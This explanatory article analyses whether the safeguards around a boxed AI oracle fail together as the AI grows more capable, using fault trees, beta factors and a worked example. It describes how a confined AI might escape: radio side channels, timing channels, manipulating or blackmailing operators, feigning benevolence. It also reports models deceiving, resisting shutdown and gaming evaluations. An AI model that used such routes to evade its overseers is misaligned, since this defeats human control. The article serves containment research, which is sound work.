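# Whether the safeguards around a boxed AI oracle fail independently or together as the AI becomes more capable

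## What a boxed oracle is and what surrounds it

A boxed oracle is an artificial intelligence (AI) that its builders cut off from the outside world and use only to answer questions. It would have no internet connection and no machinery to operate. AI safety researchers developed the idea to get useful work from a system that might be far more intelligent than its makers and whose goals nobody could be sure of. Because the answers themselves could do harm, and because the AI might find some other way out, proposals for boxed oracles usually combine several protections in the hope that if one fails, another will still hold. That hope is reasonable only if the protections do not all fail at once, and a more capable AI may make each of them more likely to fail.

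### Oracles and boxes

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle by its behaviour, as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". A box is the set of barriers that enforces this behaviour from outside, whatever the AI would do if left free. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) took up a question about "leakproofing" that the philosopher David Chalmers had raised. He called the task of building a box the AI confinement problem, and hoped only that a better box might delay the harm. Other writers use the terms boxing or containment, and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats all three terms as synonyms.

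In principle one could have an oracle without a box, an AI that answers questions and simply never tries anything else. One could also box an AI that is no oracle, for instance a program under test. In practice the two ideas travel together, so much so that, according to Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI safety, people sometimes take the study of oracles to be the study of boxed ones. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, build both into a single definition: the system can affect its surroundings only by answering questions over one output channel. (Computer scientists use "oracle" for something else, an imaginary black box that solves a given problem instantly, and a commenter on the Arbital page grumbles about the overlap.)

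The usual argument for containment starts from what Babcock and colleagues call the "AI drives" thesis, which holds that an advanced AI with almost any goal will develop certain subgoals, such as preserving itself and acquiring resources, because these help with nearly everything else. Such an AI might copy itself onto other computers, behave well until it was beyond anyone's control, or falsify its own safety tests. Testing is also dangerous in itself, because somebody has to run an AI to learn whether it is safe. Babcock and colleagues therefore treat containment as a tool for the testing period, not as a lasting solution. They allow that the thesis may be false, in which case they would keep it as an upper bound on how hard the problem could get.

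In 2017 that was mostly theory. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, cite evidence from real models of deception, self-preservation, resistance to shutdown, and the ability to notice an evaluation and adjust to it. They attribute these behaviors to training, in which models learn to imitate people, plausibly including people's drives, and developers then reward outputs for their effect on whoever is judging them. They propose training a predictor so that it never acquires a stake in the effects of its predictions, whereas they describe the older tradition as containing a superintelligence that is already fully formed. If such training works, a box is much less necessary, and boxing an oracle is meant for developers who cannot be sure that it has worked.

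Even a perfect box has to let answers out. Armstrong and O'Rourke list ways an AI might exploit this: it could manipulate, blackmail or bribe its users, feign benevolence, or give answers whose indirect effects eventually lead to its release. They then assume the worst case, that at least one of the AI's possible outputs leads to escape and that the AI will find it. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) ask why any highly capable oracle would not try to tamper with its containment. They cite the 2012 paper for the view that isolating an AI guarantees little when its aims differ from its users'.

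### The four safeguards

So proposals add to the walls. The protections fall into four kinds, and each has a different route to close.

- An output limit caps the number or the length of the answers, to stop the AI from sending anything long enough to carry a dangerous design or a persuasive message.
- Verification places a check between an answer and its use, to stop people from relying on an answer that is false or that conceals something harmful. The verifier can be a proof checker, a person or another AI model.
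- Isolation stops information or influence from leaving by a side channel, which is any route other than the permitted answer: a forgotten network connection, say, or the faint radio noise that circuits give off.
- Operator resistance stops the AI from talking its way out. The operators are the people who question the oracle, read its answers or can change its safeguards, and in informal role-plays people acting the AI's part have won their release surprisingly often.

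### The provability oracle

*Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, shows how these protections accumulate. It is a dialogue between Alice, who thinks an AI that only answers questions sounds safe, and Bob, who disagrees. The second half is an unfinished draft in clipped notes, so a few steps of the argument need filling in.

Bob first objects that the builders might get the AI's goals wrong, so that it starts to want something besides answering questions. They could then only hope that it would do nothing else. Alice responds by proposing physical confinement. She would put the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robots attached and a single radio link to send answers to Earth. Even if its goals went wrong, the AI would still be stuck on the Moon, unable to physically move anything.

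Bob points out that the chamber gives off radio waves, which depend on how electrons flow in the transistors and therefore on what the AI computes. An AI that understood its own hardware might use them to transmit information. Alice therefore runs the AI inside three nested layers of sandboxed simulation, which use software to separate it from the rest of the machine, and tells it nothing about the hardware or the layers. If the AI cannot work out how its computations affect the radio waves, it cannot easily exploit them.

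But the box also has an intended output channel, which a human reads. Bob says the AI can manipulate that human. Alice proposes not telling the AI about humans, but Bob doubts that it would stay ignorant for long, since it could deduce a great deal from reading its own code. Alice then proposes limiting its output instead, to an answer of a few bits, which leaves little room for persuasion.

Bob responds "timing problem", meaning that an answer carries information in when it arrives as well as in what it says. A three-bit answer allows eight different messages. If the AI can also choose which of 1,024 seconds to reply in, the delay adds ten bits, for a total of 8,192 possible messages. Alice's fix is to control the timing, for instance by releasing every answer at a fixed moment even if the AI finishes early.

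An AI limited to a few bits of output can still answer a useful question, such as which of two policies is the better way out of the world's AI predicament. But the person asking would need a reason to trust the answer, because limiting how much the AI can say doesn't make what it says true. If the decision is large enough, an AI with the wrong goals could use a single bit to steer the future toward a hostile successor.

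Alice responds with the last version. People choose a theorem in advance, and the AI writes a proof of it in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a standard set of axioms from which most of mathematics follows. The proof goes into a verifier, a simple program that checks each step against the rules and outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if not. Thermite then destroys the verifier. Bob grants that this complete system might work, but complains that it is now useless.

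Each addition addresses an objection to the previous version, and most matter only because of what is already in place. Controlling the timing of the output does little good while the AI can still send whole paragraphs. In the final system, the AI may write a proof of any length, since no person will read it. The verifier lets people trust a 1 even if the AI is hostile, provided that the verifier is correct and people have stated the theorem properly. No limit on length could do this. The AI's one remaining freedom is to withhold a proof it has found, so a 0 proves nothing about the theorem.

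Alice's example of a question for the machine was whether ZF proves the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis now has a machine-checked proof, in a logic somewhat different from ZF. The mathematician Levent Alpöge released it on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* records that Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a precaution that would have pleased Bob: several checkers examined an inert export of the proof, out of reach of any malicious code in the source files.

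Dozens of people compiled the source files on their own machines, and Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide to the argument with the help of three AI systems. Alice's rules would forbid all of this. The ideas in a proof are what mathematicians most want from it, and they would be lost in her design because the checker is burned with thermite.

### Where the safeguards belong among methods of control

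Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom analyse and criticise various methods of controlling an oracle. Such methods fall roughly into three groups, which are enough to place the four safeguards. Capability control restricts what the AI can do, motivational control shapes what it tries to do, and checks and balances have several AIs watch one another.

Isolation and the output limit are clearly forms of capability control. So is verification by a proof checker, because it narrows the set of answers that can get through. Verification by another AI model belongs under checks and balances. Operator resistance is harder to classify because it is a property of people rather than the machine, but capability control is the closest fit. A stubborn operator limits what the AI can achieve by talking without changing any motivation it has to talk.

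The four safeguards try to block escape without removing the AI's reason to attempt it, so none of them is motivational control. They depend either on some limit to the AI's abilities or on a guarantee that those abilities cannot affect. By contrast, the counterfactual oracle that Armstrong and O'Rourke propose tries to remove the reason to escape. On a small, random share of occasions, an automated system hides the AI's answer from everybody, waits to see what happens in the world, and rewards the AI for accuracy. On all other occasions, people read the answer and the AI gets no reward. Manipulating readers therefore cannot increase the AI's reward, because nobody reads the answers that are rewarded.

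A newer scheme makes the second possibility more precise. *Containment Verification* (2026) separates methods that act on the AI itself from methods that act on the layer between the AI and the world, and grades each by the strongest guarantee it can reach. Training methods depend on what the AI has learned, so their guarantees hold at best over a distribution of cases, while a formally verified container can have a guarantee that holds in every case. That universal guarantee rests on an assumption called effect exclusivity, which is effectively an assumption of isolation: every outside effect the AI can have passes through the container's own interface. If a side channel exists, the proof about the container is still valid, but the AI can affect the world without going through the container.

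### Three ways of failing together

Adding safeguards is worthwhile only if they do not all fail on the same occasions. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which ten safety techniques that always fail at the same time protect no better than one. The danger for a boxed oracle is joint failure, in which every safeguard needed on a given occasion fails. Engineers call failures independent when learning of one does not change the probability of another. Safeguard failures can lack this independence in three ways, which call for different repairs.

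As an AI becomes more capable, meaning better at achieving goals across many kinds of task, all the safeguards around it can weaken. Even if the safeguards had no part in common and were built by teams that never met, an AI that improved at everything would become more persuasive to the operator, better at slipping a flawed answer past a reviewer and quicker to spot a side channel. This could happen without anything in the box breaking or anyone making a mistake. If the AI persuades the operator to give in, that is also evidence that it is more capable than people thought, and so that the other safeguards are more likely to fail. Whether these skills do rise together is an empirical question, and a safeguard that works equally well against any AI would not weaken in this way.

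Safeguards can also share a component. If Alice's three nested sandboxes all run the same software, a bug that opens the innermost may well open the other two. A single employee who reads the answers, judges whether they are sound and holds the key to the chamber is also a shared component. Nuclear engineers have long worried about such common cause failures, which the IAEA, the United Nations' atomic energy agency, defines as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". The *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems* reserves the term "common mode" for cases where several items fail in the same manner, as the sandboxes would. These failures can happen without the AI becoming more capable, because the flaw was there from the start. Babcock and colleagues recommend using several dissimilar containment mechanisms, so that one vulnerability does not open the whole container.

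One failure can also cause the next. An operator whom the AI has persuaded may lift the output limit for one question, the longer answer may persuade a colleague, and the colleague may connect the machine to a network. The *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems* lists such propagating failures as cascades. The safeguards in a cascade need not share any part, and the later ones might have held indefinitely if the earlier ones had not failed. The risk of a cascade depends on which safeguards can make others fail. Operators can do this to nearly all of them. A checker that emits a single bit should be able to do it to almost none, unless a cleverly malformed proof has taken control of it. In that case, destroying the corrupted machine with the thermite prevents it from passing anything on.

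## How the chance of joint failure is calculated

How much protection four safeguards provide depends on how they are arranged. Engineers describe such arrangements with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The diagram joins failures at AND junctions, where all of them must happen for the sequence to continue towards the accident, and at OR junctions, where any one is enough.

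For a boxed oracle, the accident at the top of the tree is harm outside the box, and an OR junction connects it to two branches. On the answer branch, a permitted answer causes the harm. The answer has to fit within the output limit, pass the verifier and get the operator to act on it, so those three safeguards sit under an AND junction and back each other up. On the isolation branch, the AI uses a side channel that bypasses those three safeguards, so a failure of isolation alone can cause the harm.

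In this tree, a safeguard fails when it lets harm through, even if it worked exactly as its builders intended. A one-bit output limit, for example, fails if one bit is enough for the AI to cause harm. A side channel counts only if it can carry something harmful, which faint radio noise with nobody listening probably can't. The tree's structure also depends on the operator being unable to switch off the other safeguards. If a persuaded operator can lift the output limit and overrule the verifier, persuasion alone is enough to let harm through, and operator resistance moves up beside isolation under the OR junction.

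The chance of harm is then

P(harm) = P(answer branch fails) + P(isolation fails) − P(both fail)

where P stands for probability. The last term is there because the first two count the occasions when both branches fail twice over. Suppose that each of the four safeguards fails with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The three on the answer branch all fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, and the total is 0.1 + 0.001 − 0.0001 = 0.1009. Nearly all of that comes from isolation. A perfect verifier would bring the total down only to 0.1.

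Dependence between failures has opposite effects at the two kinds of junction. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, call dependence positive when one failure makes another more likely. Compared with independence, positive dependence raises the chance that both safeguards fail and lowers the chance that at least one does. If two safeguards fail on 10% and 5% of occasions, and do so independently, both fail on 0.5% of occasions and at least one fails on 14.5%. If the better safeguard fails only when the worse one does, both fail on 5% of occasions and at least one fails on 10%.

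The total risk therefore rises if the three safeguards on the answer branch tend to fail together, but falls slightly if that branch and isolation tend to fail together. False alarms follow the opposite pattern from missed dangers. Writing about checks on AI agents in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) points out that a danger gets through only if every layer misses it, but one overcautious layer is enough to stop a harmless action.

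### Between independence and complete overlap

The simplest calculation for the answer branch is the product rule. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities that the output limit, the verifier and the operator fail, and the failures are independent, then all three fail with probability

p₁ × p₂ × p₃

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats this rule as the arithmetic behind all layered defence, and says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The rule can make layers look very valuable. In the example from *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, each of ten techniques fails with probability 0.1, so if they were independent, the probability that all ten fail together would be one in ten billion. A single technique with a failure probability of 0.01 would fail far more often than that, but less often than ten techniques that always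 fail together, whose joint failure probability is still 0.1.

Without independence, the separate failure rates leave a wide range open. For two safeguards, the probability that both fail must lie between

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) and min(p₁, p₂)

The chance that both safeguards fail is at most the smaller of their two failure rates, because they cannot both fail more often than the better one does. The lower limit is zero unless the two rates add up to more than 100%, which happens only when at least one safeguard is poor. If one fails 70% of the time and the other 60%, for example, both must fail together at least 30% of the time. These limits are old results in probability, and *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies them to pairs of AI models that judge the same claims. For error rates of 10% and 5%, the paper notes that the maximum joint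 rate of 5% is ten times the 0.5% expected if the errors are independent. Testing each safeguard separately, however carefully, does not narrow that gap.

To say where in the range a pair lies, one needs a measure of how far the failures go together. Gorbett and colleagues use the correlation coefficient ρ (the Greek letter rho). Give each safeguard a score of 1 when it fails and 0 when it holds. Then ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two scores, and the probability that both fail is

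p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the product rule. The second adds the overlap due to correlation. Its square root is the product of the two scores' standard deviations, which measure how much each score varies. With error rates of 10% and 5%, a correlation of 0.3 gives a joint failure rate of about 2.5%, five times the 0.5% expected if the safeguards failed independently. The joint rate can't exceed 5%, the smaller of the two error rates, so ρ can't exceed about 0.69 for this pair. Two safeguards with unequal failure rates can't have perfectly correlated failures, since the worse one sometimes fails alone.

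Gorbett and colleagues use the two terms to warn that a designer who replaces a safeguard with one of a very different kind may lower ρ but still end up worse off if the new one fails more often. Suppose the designer replaces the safeguard that fails 5% of the time with one that fails 15% of the time, and the correlation falls from 0.3 to 0.15. The chance of joint failure still rises from about 2.5% to 3.1%.

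Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes a dependency factor, D, the actual rate at which two components fail together divided by the rate that the product rule predicts. Independent failures give D = 1. Two AI reviewers in Yang's tests missed 5.2% of dangerous actions together where the product rule predicted 1.1%, so their D was about 4.7. D can also fall below 1. In tests of deliberately different programs for a nuclear protection system, Bishop found pairs of faults that never coincided, because one fault always produced a wrong 1 and the other always produced a wrong 0.

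Safeguards around an oracle are unlikely to benefit in this way. When an answer is harmful, the only mistake that matters is letting it through. A reviewer whose mistakes are all rejections of harmless answers never lets a harmful one through, so its mistakes don't offset another reviewer's failures on harmful answers.

With three safeguards, the correlation between each pair is not enough to calculate the probability that all three fail. Suppose each fails with probability 0.1 and each pair fails together with probability 0.0325, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.25. The probability that all three fail could then be anything from zero, if the third safeguard always holds when the other two fail, to 0.0325, if it always fails when they do. Narrowing that range requires some account of why the failures coincide.

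### The beta factor

Nuclear engineering has had such an account since 1975, when K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model. Rausand and Lundteigen describe it as perhaps the most commonly used approach across industries. It divides the failures of a component into two kinds. A fraction β (beta) come from a common cause that disables every similar component at once, and the rest strike each component separately. For n safeguards that each fail with probability p, a simple version gives the probability of joint failure as roughly

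βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The first term is the probability of a common-cause failure, and the second applies the product rule to the remaining failure probability. If p = 0.1 and β = 0.1, two safeguards fail together with probability 0.0181, three with probability 0.0107, and four with probability 0.0101. Adding more safeguards makes almost no difference, because it doesn't change the first term.

*SAGE* (2026), a framework for layered guardrails on generative AI, proves a related result that does not require the layers to be alike. Let γ (gamma) be an upper limit on the probability of some event that degrades all the layers together, and suppose that without this event the layers fail independently, with probabilities of at most ε₁, ε₂ and so on. The probability that every layer fails is then at most γ plus the product of the ε's. Adding layers or improving individual ones can never bring this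 bound below γ, so if γ exceeds the acceptable risk, the bound does too. The true risk may be lower, since the event might not make every layer fail, but relying on that would require further evidence.

Engineers estimate β from expert judgment, checklists or records of real failures, according to Rausand and Lundteigen. One checklist, in the international safety standard IEC 61508, gives values between 0.5% and 5% for the computers that make safety decisions, and between 1% and 10% for the sensors and valves around them. Another, which Humphreys proposed in 1987, grades factors such as the separation of components, their similarity and the training of staff. Its values range from about 0.1% for the best grade on every factor to 30% for the worst. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the scores in the IEC checklist look arbitrary and are unexplained.

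A more serious difficulty for a boxed oracle is that β, the share of failures that have a common cause, probably changes with the AI's capability. Some failures, such as a reviewer pressing the wrong key or a technician forgetting to unplug a cable, would happen at much the same rate however skilled the AI was. Failures that the AI causes through its skill should become more common as it improves, and if its skills do rise together, these failures should make up a growing share of the total. A β estimated from tests on a weak AI would then be too low for a strong one.

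Engineers recognize that some common causes of failure build up gradually. Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish sudden shocks from failures that accumulate under rising stress, such as heat, humidity or vibration. Growing AI capability resembles rising stress, but a pump's designers usually know the temperatures it will operate at, while a more capable AI may exceed anything the safeguards were tested against.

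The model also assumes that the components are alike. When they are not, analysts usually use the geometric mean of their failure rates. Rausand and Lundteigen consider this adequate when the rates are similar, but possibly unrealistic when they are not. The failure rates of a proof checker and a tired employee could easily differ by several orders of magnitude.

β is a device for causes that the analyst cannot list or has no data on. When engineers can name a cause, they may instead put it into the model explicitly. They handle earthquakes this way, by estimating how likely each component is to fail at each strength of shaking and then combining the results over the strengths that might occur. Capability can take the place of shaking.

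### When capability is the common cause

Let C be the AI's capability, and let p₁(C), p₂(C) and p₃(C) be the probabilities that the output limit, the verifier and the operator fail against an AI of that capability. Assume, generously, that once C is fixed the three failures are independent. An AI of capability C then defeats all three with probability p₁(C)p₂(C)p₃(C). But nobody knows C exactly, so the overall probability is the average of that product over the possible values of C, each weighted by how likely it is. Mathematicians write this average as

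E[p₁(C)p₂(C)p₃(C)]

where E stands for expected value. Somebody who applies the product rule to average failure rates calculates E[p₁(C)] × E[p₂(C)] × E[p₃(C)] instead. If all three probabilities rise with capability, the first expression is never smaller than the second, and it is usually larger.

The proof is short. Begin with two safeguards and imagine drawing two capabilities, C and C′, separately from the same range of possibilities. Whichever AI is more capable is at least as likely as the other to defeat the first safeguard, and the same goes for the second. So the differences p₁(C) − p₁(C′) and p₂(C) − p₂(C′) never have opposite signs, and their product is never negative. Multiplying out and averaging over all possible draws gives

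2E[p₁(C)p₂(C)] − 2E[p₁(C)]E[p₂(C)] ≥ 0

which is the result for two safeguards. For three, notice that p₁(C)p₂(C) is itself a probability that rises with capability. Treat it as a single safeguard, pair it with p₃(C), and repeat the argument.

For two safeguards, the product rule underestimates the chance of joint failure by the covariance of p₁(C) and p₂(C), which measures how much they rise and fall together. If either is constant, the covariance is zero and the product rule is correct. A capability-insensitive safeguard has a guarantee that covers every possible output, however capable the AI is, so it adds protection that does not weaken when greater capability weakens the other safeguards.

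The spread in C may be a real difference between occasions, as when a laboratory puts many AIs through the same box, or it may reflect developers' uncertainty about the definite capability of a single AI. The algebra is the same in both cases, and risk analysts have met the second before. Deng (2018) describes how putting average values into a risk model gives nearly the true average risk only if one ignores the "state-of-knowledge correlation", which arises when the same uncertain quantity affects several components. For example, if a plant has two valves of the same make and that make is less reliable than the engineer expected, both valves are more likely to fail than the engineer estimated.

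This argument assumes that the failure probabilities rise together, but they need not. An operator might become warier of an AI known to be highly capable and refuse requests they would grant a less capable one. Where that happens, p₃(C) would fall as C rises, and the product rule might overstate the danger.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* examines seven methods of training and controlling AI for shared weaknesses, and identifies very high or suddenly rising capability as a problem for at least four of them. This gives some reason to expect safeguards to weaken together as capability rises, although the analysis is theoretical and the paper describes it as exploratory. The methods it covers also mostly act on the AI itself, whereas a box surrounds it.

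### Eckhardt and Lee's model of software failure

Software engineers reached the same mathematics in the 1980s while trying to make critical programs more reliable. Their method was to have separate teams write the same program, run all the versions at once and take a majority vote. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA report (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), showed why it would generally be wrong to assume that the teams' mistakes were independent, even if the teams never spoke to one another.

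The variable in their model is the input, x, that a program receives. They write θ(x) for the proportion of all the programs that competent people might write to the specification that would fail on x. Some inputs trip up nobody, while a few awkward ones trip up many programmers, however separately they work. Now choose two programs and an input at random. The probability that both programs fail is the average of θ(x)², and

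average of θ(x)² = (average of θ(x))² + variance of θ(x)

The first term on the right is the value the product rule gives. The variance measures how much the difficulty varies across inputs, and it is zero only if essentially every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought that unlikely in most applications. They also stressed that failures can be rare without being independent.

Their illustration uses two coins. Each lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. Someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if they were independent, the probability of two tails would be 0.25. The actual probability is half of 0.4² plus half of 0.6², or 0.26. It is higher because both coins are tossed under the same condition, even though neither affects the other.

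The gap can be far larger with software. Lacking data, Eckhardt and Lee made up a plausible distribution in which about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and each of the rest causes between 1% and 10% of programs to fail. The average program then fails about twice in 10,000 runs. Two programs would both fail about six times in a million runs, roughly 150 times as often as the product rule predicts. They calculated that majority voting would need seventeen versions to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if the versions failed independently.

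Bishop reports that the Knight and Leveson experiment, with 27 versions of one program, then rejected with high confidence the hypothesis that versions fail independently. By 2001 few people still defended it. *Modeling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) treats independence between versions as untenable, and adds that this makes it hard for engineers to evaluate exactly how reliable any particular combination of versions is.

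When the model is applied to an oracle, capability replaces the input and safeguards replace the programs. But Eckhardt and Lee draw all their programs from a single population, so every version has the same θ(x), and because a variance cannot be negative, dependence can only raise the chance of joint failure. An output limit and an operator are hardly two samples from one population, so a later generalisation, *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, is a better match. Its versions come from different development methods, and in that model using diverse methods lowers the chance that several versions fail at once. Bishop explains that the inputs that are hard for one method need not be hard for another, and that in principle the failures could even be negatively correlated. Similarly, safeguards that respond differently to capability are less likely to fail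 together than safeguards that all weaken at the same point.

Eckhardt and Lee's original variable also matters for an oracle, because some questions are harder to check than others at any level of capability. An answer about an unfamiliar branch of biochemistry may be hard for the verifier to assess and for the operator to doubt, so the two would tend to fail on the same questions even if everyone knew exactly how capable the AI was.

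A further problem with borrowing from software is that Eckhardt and Lee's model averages over inputs that arrive at random from the program's surroundings, whereas a hostile oracle chooses its answers. It can look for the answer most likely to defeat every safeguard together. In the made-up distribution above, the hardest inputs make 10% of programs fail. An adversary who always picked one of those would make two programs fail together one time in a hundred, well over a thousand times as often as random inputs would.

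Yang similarly warns that near-independence measured on a fixed set of test cases does not protect against an attack aimed at whatever all the layers miss. A more capable AI can presumably search better for answers that every layer misses. So the assumption that failures are independent at each fixed capability is likely to be least accurate for the most capable AIs, and estimates of joint failure that rely on it are more likely to be too low than too high.

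### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the boxed AI has high capability with probability 0.1 and low capability otherwise. Each of the three safeguards on the answer branch fails with probability 0.05 if capability is low and 0.55 if it is high. At either capability level, the failures are independent of one another.

| | Low capability | High capability | Overall |
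|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of this level | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| One given safeguard fails | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| All three fail | 0.000125 | 0.166 | 0.017 |
| All three fail, if one of them always fails at 0.1 | 0.00025 | 0.030 | 0.003 |

Each safeguard fails one time in ten on average (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.1), so the product rule gives a joint failure rate of 0.1³ = 0.001. The true rate is 0.9 × 0.05³ + 0.1 × 0.55³, or about 0.017. This is about 17 times as high, and over 99% of it comes from the one case in ten where the AI is highly capable.

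The chance that the AI is highly capable starts at 10%. If the first safeguard fails, that chance rises to 55%, because a highly capable AI is eleven times as likely as a less capable one to defeat it, and the second safeguard now fails with probability 0.325. If the second also fails, the chance of high capability rises to 93%, and the third fails with probability 0.515, compared with an average of 0.1.

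Yang expresses such results as an equivalent number of independent layers, and by that measure these three safeguards are equivalent to about 1.8. The beta factor describes them less well, because no single β fits even this small example. Reproducing the joint failure rate of all three requires a β of 0.16, which is above the range that the IEC checklist gives for any equipment, although the three safeguards have no component in common. Reproducing the rate for only two of them requires a β of 0.27. If the chance of high capability rose from a tenth to a half, the β for all three would rise from 0.16 to 0.24. A single β would fit even less well if capability kept growing.

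Adding more safeguards of the same kind would reduce the risk, but slowly, because against a highly capable AI each extra one only multiplies it by 0.55. Ten of them would all fail about once in 4,000 occasions, compared with one in ten if they always failed together and one in ten billion if they failed independently.

Replacing one of the three with a safeguard that fails with probability 0.1 whatever the AI's capability lowers the joint failure rate from about 0.017 to about 0.003, even though the new safeguard fails as often on average as the old one. A safeguard that weakens with capability as the others do would have to fail less than 2% of the time on average to give the same improvement. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic, recommending that research often favour techniques that fail on different occasions from the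 rest over techniques that fail less often.

Replacing a second safeguard in the same way lowers the chance of joint failure to 0.001, the figure given by the product rule, because only one safeguard's failure rate then varies with capability and no two can rise together. But the replacement's failure rate must not depend on the AI's capability. A proof checker with a bug that only a very capable AI could find and exploit would not qualify, because its failure rate would rise with capability.

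Suppose instead that the developers find out that the AI is highly capable. The failures were correlated only because the AI's capability was uncertain, so they are now independent, and the product rule gives the exact chance of joint failure, which is 0.55³, or about one in six. Each safeguard is 11 times as likely to fail as it would be with a low-capability AI, and all three are 1,331 times as likely to fail together. Safeguards can therefore be independent in the engineers' sense and still become far less safe. A developer who measured 5% failure rates on an earlier, weaker AI and multiplied them would expect a joint failure about once in 8,000 answers.

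Over enough questions, the product rule overstates the risk of joint failure. If the AI's capability stays the same from one question to the next, and the outcomes are otherwise independent, the chance of at least one joint failure in 100 questions is about 11%, close to the 9.5% implied by the product rule's 0.001 per question. Over 1,000 questions the true figure is about 21%, while the product rule gives 63%. The true figure grows more slowly because a highly capable AI would almost certainly have got through within the first hundred questions, and most of the remaining risk comes from the small chance that a weak one gets through. One failure is enough to do the harm, so the questions combine through an OR junction, where positive dependence lowers the risk. The product rule still understates the risk for anyone who asks only a few questions or who has a highly capable AI.

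The calculation so far leaves out the other branch of the tree, isolation. If isolation has the same failure probabilities as the other safeguards, 0.05 at low capability and 0.55 at high, the total chance of harm on one occasion is about 0.108. Replacing one of the safeguards on the answer branch with the one whose failure probability is 0.1 at both capability levels cuts that branch's risk by four fifths, but lowers the total only to about 0.102. The replacement would make much difference to the total only if isolation failed far less often than one time in ten.

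## Limits on how much the oracle can say

Two output limits of the same size can hold up differently as the AI becomes more capable, depending on how people decided that the size was safe. One form of limit weakens as the AI improves, while another comes close to the most valuable safeguard in the worked example above, whose failure rate stays the same however capable the AI becomes.

### The counting argument

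A bit is a choice between two possibilities, so an answer of n bits can take at most 2ⁿ forms. One bit allows two answers, and ten bits allow 1,024. No AI, however capable, can send a third answer through a channel that carries only "yes" and "no". If people have checked every possible answer beforehand and correctly judged that they could safely act on any of them, the AI can only choose among safe outcomes, regardless of its capability.

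Christiano (2010), in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, gave an early version of the argument as a story about a hostile genie in a bottle. A filter between the genie and its owner reports only whether the genie has solved the owner's problem, which is one bit. Christiano rejects a filter that lets through any message that solves the problem, because a valid solution could also contain a threat or a trick. With only one bit, the owner can consider everything the genie might do and be fairly sure that it won't think of something cleverer.

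*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) applies the same count to present-day AI agents, which use a language model to operate software tools. A small, predictable program sits between the model and the tools, and passes on only messages from a fixed list D. If D has |D| entries, each message carries at most

log₂(|D| + 1) bits

where the extra 1 leaves room for a single signal meaning "not on the list". A list of 31 entries therefore gives a limit of five bits, even if somebody has fed the model malicious instructions.

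Each entry on the list of permitted outputs has to be narrow. *Containment Verification* finds that a short list of fixed actions gives a strong guarantee, but that the guarantee fails if the interface includes a general-purpose command line, because an AI can use one to take almost any action. A form with three permitted replies has the same problem if one of them allows free text. The guarantee also doesn't cover persuasion or truthfulness, so proving that the AI can send only the listed messages doesn't show that those messages are safe to read.

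### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke built a design around this idea. They describe the oracle's situation as a very small Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards that depend on its actions. A person has just asked a question, and the AI chooses one output from o₁, o₂, …, oₙ and e. The ordinary outputs, o₁ to oₙ, end the episode. The escape action, e, eventually leads to the AI's release and earns the highest possible reward, so any AI that maximises reward will choose it.

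Armstrong and O'Rourke respond by restricting the AI to a list L of permitted answers that excludes e, and they call the result a low-bandwidth oracle. The AI would still prefer to escape, but it cannot send the message that would free it. In the most extreme version, people ask a single question and L contains only "yes" and "no".

The list also defines part of the question. If L contains the companies on a stock exchange, the question might be which share will do best over the next week. The AI then earns

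(|L| − r) / (|L| − 1)

where r is the rank of the company it chose once the week is over. The best performer earns 1 and the worst earns 0. Some answers are harder to grade. If people ask which of several research projects to fund, they never see how the others would have gone, so Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding one project at random and rewarding the AI for how much better its choice did.

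People act on these answers, and this creates a difficulty that the length of the answer has nothing to do with. If investors buy whatever share the oracle names, the price goes up and the prediction comes true. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, raise a similar concern about oracles that people judge on predictive accuracy, since their answers can still manipulate the world. For Armstrong and O'Rourke, the worst questions are those where an unlikely outcome becomes likely because the oracle names it, so that it determines the outcome instead of describing it. They prefer questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle says anything. (The counterfactual oracle avoids the problem by earning rewards only for answers that nobody reads.)

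Anyone who reviews the list therefore has to consider both whether each entry looks harmful and what would happen if people believed it. Even a harmless-looking company name might be an unsafe answer if the company is building its own AI without a box and a surge of investment would help it finish.

### A reviewed list and a length cap

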